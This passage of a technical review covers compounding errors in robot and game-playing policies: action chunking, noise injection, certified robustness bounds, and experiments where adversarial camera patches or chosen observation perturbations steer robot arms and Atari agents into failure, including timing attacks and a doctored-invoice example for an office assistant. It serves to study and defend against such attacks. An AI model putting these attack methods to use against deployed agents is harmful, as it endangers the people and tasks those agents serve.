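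During a chunk the commands are fixed, so the system's stability shrinks any gap between two runs. At the next decision, the policy may respond differently to the two states and widen the gap again. The chunk has to be long enough for the shrinking to outweigh this widening. As a rough illustration, if the gap shrinks by 10% per step and each new decision can multiply it by five, 16 steps are enough, since 5 × 0.9^16 is about 0.93. Because the shrinking is exponential, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the widening factor.

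The theorem assumes that the real system is stable in open loop and that the policy's action does not change too quickly with the state. It also assumes that the policy plans each chunk of actions on an internal model that the policy stabilizes, although this model need not resemble the real system. Under these conditions, the total squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared error on expert data, and this constant does not depend on the horizon. The guarantee holds only if the robot executes the whole chunk, so it does not cover a robot that predicts 16 actions and uses only the first.

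Zhang and colleagues tested this on the difficult construction from the earlier proof, using 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Every policy had a training error of at most one in a million, but errors still grew exponentially with frequent feedback. Longer chunks reduced them. On Tool Hang, a precise insertion task for a simulated arm, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while very long chunks lowered it again. Predicting more actions without executing them helped less. They did not require the policy to stabilize an internal model in either test, so chunking can help even where the theorem's conditions may not hold.

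Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without the low-level controllers that steady a robot arm. The theory predicts this, because errors can grow during a chunk if the system is unstable on its own.

Other researchers doubt that stability is the main reason chunking works in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. Older observations can help because the robot had drifted less when they were made. On Tool Hang, however, the delayed policy succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for the chunked policy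 and 28% for the single-step policy.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit of chunking to human demonstrators' use of memory. A person may pause before pulling a drawer, and a policy that receives only the latest image cannot determine how long it has waited. When they gave policies a long enough history, replanning at every step worked best. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang result may reflect a small training set or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. These objections don't affect the theorem, but they make the success of chunking weak evidence that a robot is stable.

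### Noise during demonstrations

For systems that are unstable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues recommend *noise injection*. While the expert demonstrates, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each action before the robot executes it, but records the action the expert intended. The robot is slightly off course much of the time, so the data include the expert's corrections.

Random noise is well suited to this because it enters the system the same way a learner's mistakes do, through the actions. Noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, so those directions receive the most demonstrations, and the directions it can hardly reach matter less.

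The guarantee requires a smooth system, smooth policies and a stable closed loop under the expert. If half the demonstrations contain noise of size σ and half are clean, the total squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's is at most of order H/σ² times the squared training error on this mixture. The bound grows linearly with the horizon H instead of exponentially. Larger noise improves it, up to a limit set by the curvature of the system and policy. The clean runs are necessary because noise can keep the expert off its usual path, so noisy runs alone may not train the learner to act correctly there.

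The experiments used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure that can fall over. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted up to 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, which repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART collected data in five rounds, while noise injection collected it all at once.

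On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large noise performed about as well as the iterative methods. The largest setting changed each action component by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At these noise levels, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. On Humanoid, noise injection was reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse because poor early policies or badly shaped noise gave them less useful data. The noise had to be smaller on Humanoid because a fall ends the demonstration.

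These results suggest that one round of disturbed demonstrations can replace much of the expert labeling that DAgger needs, at least when the learner stays close to the expert's path.

### How often simulated robots are stable

The chunking theorem assumes that errors shrink at one rate across the whole system. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested that assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, to one action and comparing the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. In the open-loop test, both runs then replayed the same commands.

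Over 24 steps, the gap clearly shrank by at least half for at most 5.5% of the states tested on any task, and clearly grew to at least double for between 3% and 31% of them. For most states, the change fell between these thresholds or was too uncertain to classify. The growth came early, and the gap tended to level off after the first eight steps. When Goyal fitted the same measurements over only those eight steps, the share of clearly growing states rose to between 40% and 85%, depending on the task and the source of the states.

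The stability formula allows early growth through the constant C, but it also requires the gap to shrink eventually, and within 24 steps it usually did not. After a short burst of growth, the gap often behaved more like the case a = 1, where it neither grows nor shrinks. That is much better than exponential growth, but if the gap persists, the effects of successive nudges can add up. The experiment did not test for this accumulation, because it used only one nudge per run.

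Replanning at every step did not reliably help. It often kept a gap from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. The robots' policies had mostly learned from undisturbed demonstrations, and Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and the actions that correct them.

### What follows for an attacker's nudge

The stability formula holds for any two sequences of actions, so it applies whether the difference between them comes from a poor prediction, a gust of wind or an attacker. *ContractionPPO* (2026) proves that a contracting system remains stable under bounded external disturbances. In its simulations, a four-legged robot trained without disturbances kept its movements within bounds while doing a handstand in wind.

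Simchowitz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues prove their results for a learner's own errors, so applying them to attackers is an inference. If an attacker can change each action by at most 0.01 and the closed loop has C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the attacker can never move the state more than 0.2 from its undisturbed course, regardless of when it makes the changes. The chunking theorem provides a loop of this kind, with √ρ in place of ρ. For ρ = 0.9, a deviation from that course then shrinks by about 5% per step instead of 10%, and the limit roughly doubles for the same C.

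The noise-injection theorem is less useful against an attacker because it bounds the average distance between learner and expert in undisturbed runs. It does not prove that the system stays stable under the learned policy when there is outside interference. The policy may recover well from perturbations like those in its training data but badly from larger ones.

An attacker can also change the camera image instead of the action. If the policy's action changes by at most L times the change in its input, an image change of size δ alters the action by at most Lδ. The state then deviates by at most C·L·δ/(1−ρ), but this bound is useful only when L is small. The invisible change that made a Pong agent miss the ball shows that a tiny input change can have a large effect on the choice of action.

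Stability may also hold only near the normal course. Cao and Xie's definition requires two runs to converge only while their actions differ by no more than a set distance, and even then it allows a small probability of failure. A cup held in a gripper may settle after a light push but fall after a slightly harder one. Random errors may rarely exceed the set distance, but an attacker can try to exceed it. Even within that distance, a deviation of 0.2 may cause a robot to miss a hole or hit a person.

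In the systems where simple policies fail, an attacker can introduce the initial error directly. This too is an inference from the proof. More training data would reduce the learner's own initial error, but not the attacker's perturbation. If the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, a perturbation of 0.01 becomes about 1.3 after 100 steps, unless something limits it earlier.

Chunking also delays the agent's response to a real disturbance. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 actions lasts 1.6 seconds, during which the policy doesn't respond to anything that happens. A stable arm may return to its planned path after a push without a new decision from the policy. But if someone moves the cup it was reaching for, stability only helps the arm follow a path that is now wrong. An altered camera image can distort every action in a chunk if it arrives at the start, but has no effect partway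 through.

*REACT* (2026) gives an example without an attacker. A robot that executed 50 actions at a time kept pouring rice after the level had passed the target mark. Replanning after every 10 actions gave it fresher observations but made it succeed less often, because the policy switched more often between different ways of doing the task. In simulation, its movements also became more than twice as jerky.

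## Proofs with an adversary: what chosen errors change

A low average error rate offers little protection once an attacker chooses what a policy observes and when. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared random noise with chosen errors on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker that observes 17 numbers about its posture and movement. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored about 4,620, and 4,480 with random noise of up to 0.05 in each normalized number. The strongest attack they tried within the same limit reduced the score to 914.

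Part of this gap arises because random changes to separate inputs mostly cancel, like the accidental nudges in the one-number model, while an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that they add up. If a model's output is an equally weighted sum of d inputs, the attacker can move it about √d times as far as random changes of the same size typically do. The factor is about 4 for the walker's 17 numbers and 84 for an Atari image of 84 by 84 pixels.

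The strongest attack learned to estimate the long-run reward of each action, then chose observations that led the walker to actions with poor estimates. Another attack changed the walker's action as much as possible at every step and left it with a reward of 4,469, so direction alone does not explain the result. A small change of action can do more harm than a large one if it comes at a worse moment.

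### What k attacked steps can cost

The damage from an attack on k steps follows from a piece of bookkeeping called the *performance-difference identity*. Imagine a forecast of a robot's final score, updated at every step. It adds the reward the robot has already collected to the reward an expert would collect, on average, by taking over now. At the start, the forecast equals the expert's score. At the end, nothing remains to collect, so it equals the robot's own score. In between, an action the expert would have taken leaves the forecast unchanged on average, and a wrong action lowers it by that action's cost. The total loss is therefore the sum of these costs over the steps the robot actually went through:

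expert's score − robot's score = average of [c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H)]

Here c(s, a) is what the robot loses by taking action a in state s and then handing over to the expert. It is zero for the expert's own action and at most μ, the recoverability parameter, for any other. The loss is therefore at most μ times the average number of wrong actions.

This argument holds whatever the reason an action was wrong, so it covers errors that an attacker causes. If the attacker causes k wrong actions and the robot makes m more by itself, the loss is at most μ(k + m). Distribution shift can make m much larger than k, because the robot may keep making mistakes after the attacker has stopped.

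The table gives the largest average loss that a single attacked step can cause, for H = 100 and one point per step. In the two middle rows, the robot keeps erring at the stated rate until one correct action puts it back on course.

| After the attacked step | Attack at step 5 | Attack at step 95 |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery is possible | 96 | 6 |
| μ = 2, robot errs 98% of the time while off course | 86 | 6 |
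| μ = 2, robot errs 80% of the time while off course | 10 | 6 |
| μ = 2, robot makes no further errors | 2 | 2 |

A robot can lose 96 points through one action or through many. If it falls down a staircase at step 5, that fall accounts for the whole loss, and nothing it does later helps. If it turns into a side corridor instead, it may lose one point for the wrong turn and one for each of the 95 later steps at which it fails to turn back. In the corridor μ is only 1, so training on recoveries could prevent almost all of the loss.

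The best time to attack also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the agent can't recover from mistakes, an early attack does the most damage. If most mistakes do little harm but one is irreversible, the attacker should wait for the step where that one can happen. For the office assistant, that step is the payment, however late in the run it comes.

If the robot can lose at most one point per step, a nudge at step t can lose it at most the H−t+1 points that remain. The damage from one nudge therefore grows at most linearly with the number of steps left, however badly the robot responds. The loss in behavior cloning can grow quadratically only because a longer run also makes a first mistake more likely. If an attacker forces a mistake at the first step, that probability is already one, so a longer run can't raise it.

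With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples an unattacked robot's average loss. If an attacker forces a mistake at the first step, the loss is far larger but only doubles, from 100 points to 200. Quadratic growth requires an error rate that persists throughout the run, for example when an attacker targets every step but rarely succeeds.

These limits depend on the damage at each step being bounded. In the one-number model of growth, where the damage at each step equals the displacement, the total damage from a single nudge grows linearly with the number of steps at a = 1 but exponentially at a = 1.1.

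The definition of μ also assumes that the expert sees the true situation after the wrong action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks that leave a task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to them. While such an attack continues, a small μ does not protect the agent, because no policy can carry out the recovery.

### The state-adversarial bound

Zhang and colleagues analyze an attack that continues at every step. In their *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, the attacker shows the agent a false state from a permitted set near the true state. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment responds according to the true one. The attacker follows a fixed rule, so the same true state always produces the same false one. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, with γ slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. These weights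 add up to 1/(1−γ), the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst attack is an ordinary decision problem, in which the attacker's actions are the false states it shows the agent and its reward is the agent's loss. Standard planning methods can solve this problem in small environments. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder. In a three-state example, the policy that is normally best earns 100 from every state, but it earns 0 when an attacker disguises the states so that it always chooses the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 50 with or without the attack. Under attack, no deterministic policy does as well as the coin flip from all three starting states, and no policy of any kind is best from all of them.

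Their bound on the damage uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Let D be the largest such distance between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in any false state the attacker may show instead. If every reward lies between −R and R, the bound on the loss is

2R·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·D

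The constant is quadratic in the effective horizon. This follows from the performance-difference identity, with the unattacked agent in place of the expert. A false observation can move at most a share D of the probability from good actions to bad ones. One bad action can reduce the return by up to 2R/(1−γ), the difference between the best and worst possible futures. The attack lasts for 1/(1−γ) effective steps, so the total loss is at most 2RD/(1−γ)². This bound corresponds to εH², except that D is a maximum over all states and permitted perturbations, whereas ε is an average.

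The published constant is slightly too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and −1 from that action onward, with γ = 0.5, and an attack raises the chance of a wrong action from 0 to 1% at each step. The loss is 0.079, which exceeds the published limit of 0.06 but not the limit of 0.08 from 2RD/(1−γ)². The difference between the two limits is negligible for long horizons.

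| γ | Effective horizon | Published constant | Corrected constant | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 182·R | 200·R | 20·R |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,802·R | 20,000·R | 200·R |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998,002·R | 2,000,000·R | 2,000·R |

The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, it is uninformative once D exceeds about 1%, because it is then larger than the largest possible loss. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, D is 1 if even one permitted perturbation of one state changes its choice. In the three-state example, the actual loss is 100, but the bound is nearly 20,000.

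Much of this looseness comes from treating every wrong action as if it could ruin the rest of the run. Suppose instead that the best and worst actions in any state differ by at most μ in eventual reward when the agent sees true states afterwards. The same derivation then gives a limit of μD/(1−γ), which is linear in the effective horizon. For R = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 1% and μ = 2, the limit falls from 200 to 2.

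Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that a bound built on the published constant can be loose in practice. They also give a version that averages the agent's sensitivity over the states it visits when nobody attacks. If an attacker can completely change the agent's action in 1% of those states and has no effect elsewhere, this version allows a loss of 198·R at γ = 0.99, which is a hundredth of the original limit but still almost the largest possible loss.

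The paper's main theorem is that deleting weights from a fixed network never raises the paper's bound on the gap between attacked and unattacked reward. This is a weaker result than the title implies, because the gap can shrink while both rewards fall. In the paper's experiments on Walker2d, measured robustness rose at first, then collapsed after more than half the weights were removed.

Although the bound is loose, it led Zhang and colleagues to a useful training method that penalizes an agent for changing its action probabilities when its observation changes slightly. With this penalty, the walker's score under the strongest attack rose from 914 to 2,468. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a worst-case score of 4,164 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, compared with 3,638 for Zhang and colleagues' method, but almost the same score on Hopper,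 a simulated one-legged robot.

In the Atari game Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that no permitted perturbation could change their trained agent's action in any frame of their test games, so the agent's score couldn't change either. In Road Runner, another Atari game, they could prove this for only 47.5% of the actions. This kind of guarantee for the total score fails if even one action is unproved.

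### Why sensitivity early in a run matters

Some attackers want a particular behavior, not a low score. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the example of making a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion. They prove a limit on the attacker's gain that holds for any target behavior. Up to a constant, the square of the gain is at most

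Σ γ^t · (sensitivity at step t)

Sensitivity here is the *KL divergence*, another measure of how far the false observation shifts the agent's action probabilities. It is averaged over the states the agent reaches at step t in unattacked runs.

The proof starts from the fact that the attacker's gain depends only on how often each state and action occurs. Changing the action at step t alters which states are likely at the next step, and through them, at every later step. The sensitivity at step t therefore affects all steps from t onward, whose total discounted weight is γ^t/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, sensitivity at step 100 counts 37% as much as sensitivity at the start, and at step 300 it counts 5% as much.

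Early steps get exponentially more weight because rewards are discounted. If all rewards in a fixed-length run counted equally, the same reasoning would weight each step in proportion to the number of steps left, as in the behavior-cloning bound with a separate error rate for each step. Because these weights come from an upper bound, a task whose one irreversible action comes late may still be most vulnerable at the end.

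Yamabe and colleagues propose a defense that penalizes sensitivity, with a penalty that shrinks by the factor γ at each step. They tested it on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with attackers who tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. One attack learned from 20 demonstrations of the target behavior, without access to the internals of the victim's network. It scored 3,962 points on window closing, compared with 4,543 for a robot trained on that task. Another attack had full access to the network but scored only 1,666, because it optimized each false observation separately instead of planning ahead.

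The time-weighted penalty and a uniform one both cut the attacker's reward from 4,505 to about 480 against the best attack on the window-closing task. The two penalties gave similar protection on most other tasks. The exception was drawer closing, where the uniform penalty cut the attacker's reward to 4, while the time-weighted penalty gave effectively no protection and left it at 4,860.

In exchange, agents with the time-weighted penalty performed 28% better on average across the ten tasks when nobody attacked them. Excluding the drawer-closing task, the average gain is about 21%. Part of this improvement could reflect a weaker penalty overall, although the advantage persisted across a wide range of penalty strengths. A comparison with a penalty concentrated on late steps would test more directly whether early sensitivity matters most.

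### Guarantees for a whole-episode attack budget

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker one budget for the entire run. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the sizes of the perturbations, √(e₁² + e₂² + …) may not exceed B. The attacker can divide this budget among the steps in any way and adapt to what the agent does. The defense, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy reads it. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

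Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 87% of the time if B is half of σ, 74% if they are equal, and 36% if B is twice σ.

The noise hides the perturbation. If the perturbation is small compared with σ, attacked and unattacked runs are statistically hard to tell apart, so any outcome has nearly the same probability in both. The guarantee covers the result of the whole run, but individual actions may still change. For example, a Pong agent can move the wrong way while the ball is far off without invalidating the guarantee.

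A similar guarantee already existed for image classifiers, but its proof fails for agents because an attacker can watch an agent's early actions, infer something about the noise it received, and adjust the later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues proved that this adaptation does not lower the worst-case guarantee. Starting from the end of the run, they moved the attacker's budget one step earlier at a time until all of it was on the first observation, and showed that the worst-case probability stayed the same each time. This does not mean that the first step is the best time to attack a real agent. Their example showing that the bound is tight is a game with only one step.

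The horizon can affect the guarantee through B, although it does not appear in the formula. An attacker who changes every observation by 0.1 uses a budget of 1 over 100 steps and 2 over 400. With σ = 1, the guarantee for the agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time is 74% at 100 steps and 36% at 400. A single perturbation of fixed size uses the same budget in a run of any length.

The smoothed agents had useful guarantees in experiments with Cartpole (a pole-balancing task) and single rounds of Pong lasting about 100 steps. They were guaranteed higher scores than undefended agents got under an actual attack, which saved its budget for steps where a wrong action looked especially harmful. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents too, the agents scored much higher than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

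The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. The theorem makes no assumptions about the environment, so its formula has to hold even where any perturbation affects all later reward. Each round of Pong is almost a fresh start, but the formula doesn't account for an agent's ability to recover.

Later work has improved these guarantees. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds for large budgets and also covers attackers who alter a limited number of actions, which is close to the case of k attacked steps. In tasks with few input numbers, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports higher guaranteed scores than earlier methods at every combination of budget and noise it tested. Computing a guarantee still requires many runs of the agent; Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 for each environment.

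An average score can also hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies agents whose training gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The extra weight generally raised the agents' guaranteed scores, especially against large attack budgets, but too much of it made them so cautious that the guaranteed scores fell again.

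The theorem behind policy smoothing applies to any event that the defender can define in advance, not only to reward. This partly answers the objection by Yamabe and colleagues that guarantees on reward do little against an attacker whose goal leaves the reward intact, though the defender must still anticipate that goal. For example, if a car stops at a certain crossing in 1% of unattacked runs, an attack with B equal to σ can raise that to at most 9%.

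The theorem also allows a perturbation to stay in the agent's memory. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, agents reused each altered observation for several decisions, and the alteration counted only once against the attacker's budget. That would fit the office assistant, which rereads a doctored email at every later step. But the guarantee requires noise large enough to hide the perturbation, and the agent has to work well despite it. If an attacker changes one digit in an invoice, the assistant could hide the change only by scrambling digits at random, and then it could not pay the right amount.

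## Experiments on game-playing and robot policies

The proofs bound the harm an adversarially chosen error can do in the worst case, but few experiments measure the harm it does in practice after the attack stops. Most experiments attack the agent at every step, or at the steps that best suit the attacker, so they measure an attacker's control over the agent better than they measure the growth of errors.

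### Choosing the moment

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked agents in five Atari games only at frames where the agent strongly preferred one action, because a wrong action there is likely to do the most damage. On average, attacking about a quarter of the frames reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. In Pong, a small change to the image made the agent miss when the ball was close to its paddle but did no harm when the ball was far away. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed to attack only one step in a driving simulator and two in Pong and Breakout.

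These results fit the performance-difference identity, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from each step, which vary widely. They aren't evidence that errors grow, because a player who misses the ball in Pong loses the point within moments.

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead agents to a particular game state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, they succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. The attacker replanned after every step, so it could correct for a failed perturbation at the next step.

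Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the attacker a goal that lasts for the whole game. They trained a second network to alter the images seen by eight agents that played Pong to win, so that the agents would instead send the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's edge. The attacked agents did this about as often as agents trained for it from scratch. The alterations were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they would not interfere with a human player. An attacker that acts at every step, as in this experiment, can keep steering the agent towards the attacker's goal, so it doesn't need errors to grow.

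### Policies cloned from demonstrations

Most of the theory about compounding errors concerns policies that copy an expert. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked five types of these policies on simulated manipulation tasks. In the easiest task, lifting a cube, random noise in the camera images left success rates between 80% and 100%. A single fixed pattern, computed for each policy and added to every image, reduced the success rates of four policies to zero. The fifth, which picks an action by scoring many random candidates, still succeeded 64% of the time.

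Harder tasks were easier to attack, which Patil and colleagues attribute to their smaller margin for error. A gripper that is slightly off can still lift a cube, but it can't fit a square nut over a rod.

One of their results bears more directly on growth. A diffusion policy plans several actions from each observation, and it withstood the fixed pattern better when it executed more of them before looking again. Patil and colleagues suggest that the policy then reads fewer altered images, which leaves less error to compound. Since the number of attacked decisions falls too, the result doesn't reveal whether each error also grew less. (The chunking theorem would predict a benefit for another reason, the arm's own stability during a chunk.)

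They also tested *randomized smoothing*, a defense from image classification that averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the image. On the cube task, it raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 25% to 98% under a stronger attack that was recomputed for each image. On Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, it made almost no difference, with a score of 0.24 compared with 0.23. This is probably because the robot can push the block well in more than one way, such as by going round it on the left or the right, and the average of two good actions may send it straight into the block.

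Attacks of this kind also work outside simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In simulation, they designed each patch from only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and left it unchanged for the rest.

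With patches designed from 30 frames, 74%, 91%, 73% and 87% of runs failed on groups of tasks with limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps, respectively. The failure rate did not rise consistently with the step limit, as it should if damage grew steadily over a run. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack works best on longer tasks, and they note that in the shortest ones the robot can often correct small deviations before the end.

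The errors were also large from the start. On the longest tasks, the patch usually changed the predicted direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after it appeared. The patch then stayed in view, so the robot may have failed because of one early error or because of a new error at every decision.

### Removing the patch partway through

*Beyond Patch Removal* separates those two explanations. Its main policy, OpenVLA-OFT, chooses actions in 0.4-second chunks of eight. The adversarial patch covers about 5% of each camera image. It may not have much effect right away, so the study counts from *onset*, the first time that the patch changes the predicted action more than a patch of random pixels normally would for two decisions in a row.

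The researchers ran each episode under five matched conditions:

- with the adversarial patch in view;
- with no disturbance;
- with a patch of random pixels, which hides the same part of the scene;
- with no patch, but with an error added to the robot's actions that is as large as the one the adversarial patch caused at that point, in a new random direction each time;
- with errors of the same size in one random direction, kept for the whole episode.

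They saved each run's state at onset and after one, two and five further chunks. They then restored each saved state, removed the disturbance, and let the unchanged policy finish the task, with the same number of steps left in every condition.

Restoring a run exactly was difficult because the simulator's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the current camera image and some settings for the furniture's position and appearance. Without the gripper command, the robot's first action could change by 0.148 on a normalized scale, which is itself the kind of perturbation under study. The researchers added the missing parts and used only checkpoints from which a replay reproduced the original run action for action.

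The table gives the recovery rates. Undisturbed runs always succeeded.

| Suite | Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Equal errors, one fixed direction | Equal errors, random directions | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| LIBERO-Long | 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| LIBERO-Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
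| LIBERO-Long | 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

Two seconds after onset, more than 60% of the attacked runs could no longer succeed, even with the patch removed. The success rate was only about 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when the patch stayed in view for the whole run, which left success at 9% on LIBERO-Long and 20% on LIBERO-Goal.

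Errors of the same size in random directions ruined only 10% of runs on LIBERO-Long and 7% on LIBERO-Goal. The direction of the attacker's errors therefore accounted for much more of the damage than their size. The pattern was consistent across tasks. After five chunks, the adversarial runs did worse than the fixed-direction runs on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and tied on the other.

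In the one-number model, an attacker does more damage by always pushing in the same direction. This seems to explain little in the fixed-direction runs, where keeping the direction fixed lowered the success rate by only 3 more percentage points on LIBERO-Long and 8 on LIBERO-Goal. But the direction in those runs was random, so it was unlikely to be the most harmful one. For example, a steady error in the wrist's angle may do no harm, while a steady push away from the cup ruins the grasp. The errors caused by the adversarial patch pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, with an average similarity of 0.81 on LIBERO-Long, where 1 means identical. The attack may therefore have worked largely by pushing in one well-chosen direction. The study does not identify the mechanism, and its controls can't rule this one out.

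A second model, the original OpenVLA, gave a similar result. It recovered in 29% of runs when the patch disappeared at onset and in 3% after five chunks, compared with 56% and 42% for the random patch. Each sample has only 33 or 34 episodes, so 3% is a single run. Both models share an underlying network, so this is weak evidence about other families of robot policy.

The study used one method of making patches and pasted them digitally into simulated images. Wang and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real arm but did not remove it during the test, so neither study measures how long a patch's harmful effects on a physical robot last after the patch is gone.

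### Linear or faster growth

The damage on LIBERO-Long is consistent with steady growth. The share of ruined runs was 22.1% at onset and then 29.3%, 35.1% and 63.8%. A straight line from the first point to the last passes within four percentage points of the other two, well inside the sampling error for about 75 episodes. The fall from 77.9% to 36.2% looks like accelerating damage partly because the table skips from two chunks to five.

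The losses look less steady when they are expressed as a share of the runs that were still recoverable. On LIBERO-Long, the attack ruined about 9% of these runs during the first chunk after onset, 8% during the second, and 18% per chunk over the next three. On LIBERO-Goal, the corresponding figures are 3%, 20% and 19%. These figures hint that losses accelerate late on LIBERO-Long, and early on LIBERO-Goal before levelling off, but the acceleration on LIBERO-Long disappears when the losses are counted in percentage points.

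A pass-or-fail measure can also hide how displacement grows, which is what the theory describes. Suppose the robot's displacement grows by the same amount in every chunk, and each run fails once displacement exceeds that run's tolerance. If few runs have a very small tolerance and many have a moderate one, failures will be rare at first and then rise quickly, as they did on LIBERO-Goal, even though displacement grows linearly. With a different spread of tolerances, failures could rise linearly while displacement grows exponentially.

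The sample also changes from point to point, because an episode counts only if all the conditions have a valid state at that point. On LIBERO-Long, eight episodes had dropped out by the fifth chunk, leaving 69. For those 69, the recovery rate at onset, the first of the curve's four points, could be anywhere from 75% to 87%, depending on how many of the eight had recovered.

The patch may also start causing errors before the measured onset. On LIBERO-Long, the median onset was step 58, and earlier errors too small to count may explain part of the 22% of runs already lost by then. On LIBERO-Goal, the median onset was step 10, when measurements began, and only 3% of runs had been lost by then.

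We therefore can't tell from the data whether the growth is linear or faster. A better test would measure the distance between the attacked and undisturbed runs at every step after the patch disappears. It would also include runs in which only one chunk is attacked, to show whether attacking five chunks in a row does more damage than the five single attacks combined.

### How the runs failed

Every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. The researchers conclude that the attack mainly made the robot too slow to finish in time and did not damage the scene irreversibly. Attacked robots did touch the scene more on LIBERO-Long, averaging 8.9 steps of contact, compared with 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 with no patch. On LIBERO-Goal there was hardly any contact in any condition, yet recovery fell almost as far, so knocking things over can't be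 the whole explanation.

The conclusion is plausible but not certain. A robot that can't pick up a can lying on its side will also keep trying until time runs out, with the can still in the workspace. Letting an expert take over from the saved states would show whether the conclusion is right. If the expert could finish nearly all of these runs, the recoverability parameter μ would be small in the states that the attack reaches, and most of the damage would come from the policy's failure to recover, which better training could prevent.

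### A trained repair and the cost of delay

The same study tested a possible repair, a small addition to the model called a *recovery adapter*. The researchers trained it on states that attacked robots had reached. It learned to choose the action that the original policy would have chosen if the patch were not in view. They tested it by switching it on one or five chunks after onset, with patches not used in training. The patch stayed in view until the end, so the success rates from this test aren't comparable with the recovery rates measured after the patch was removed.

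| Training | LIBERO-Long, on after 1 chunk | LIBERO-Long, on after 5 chunks | LIBERO-Goal, on after 1 chunk | LIBERO-Goal, on after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
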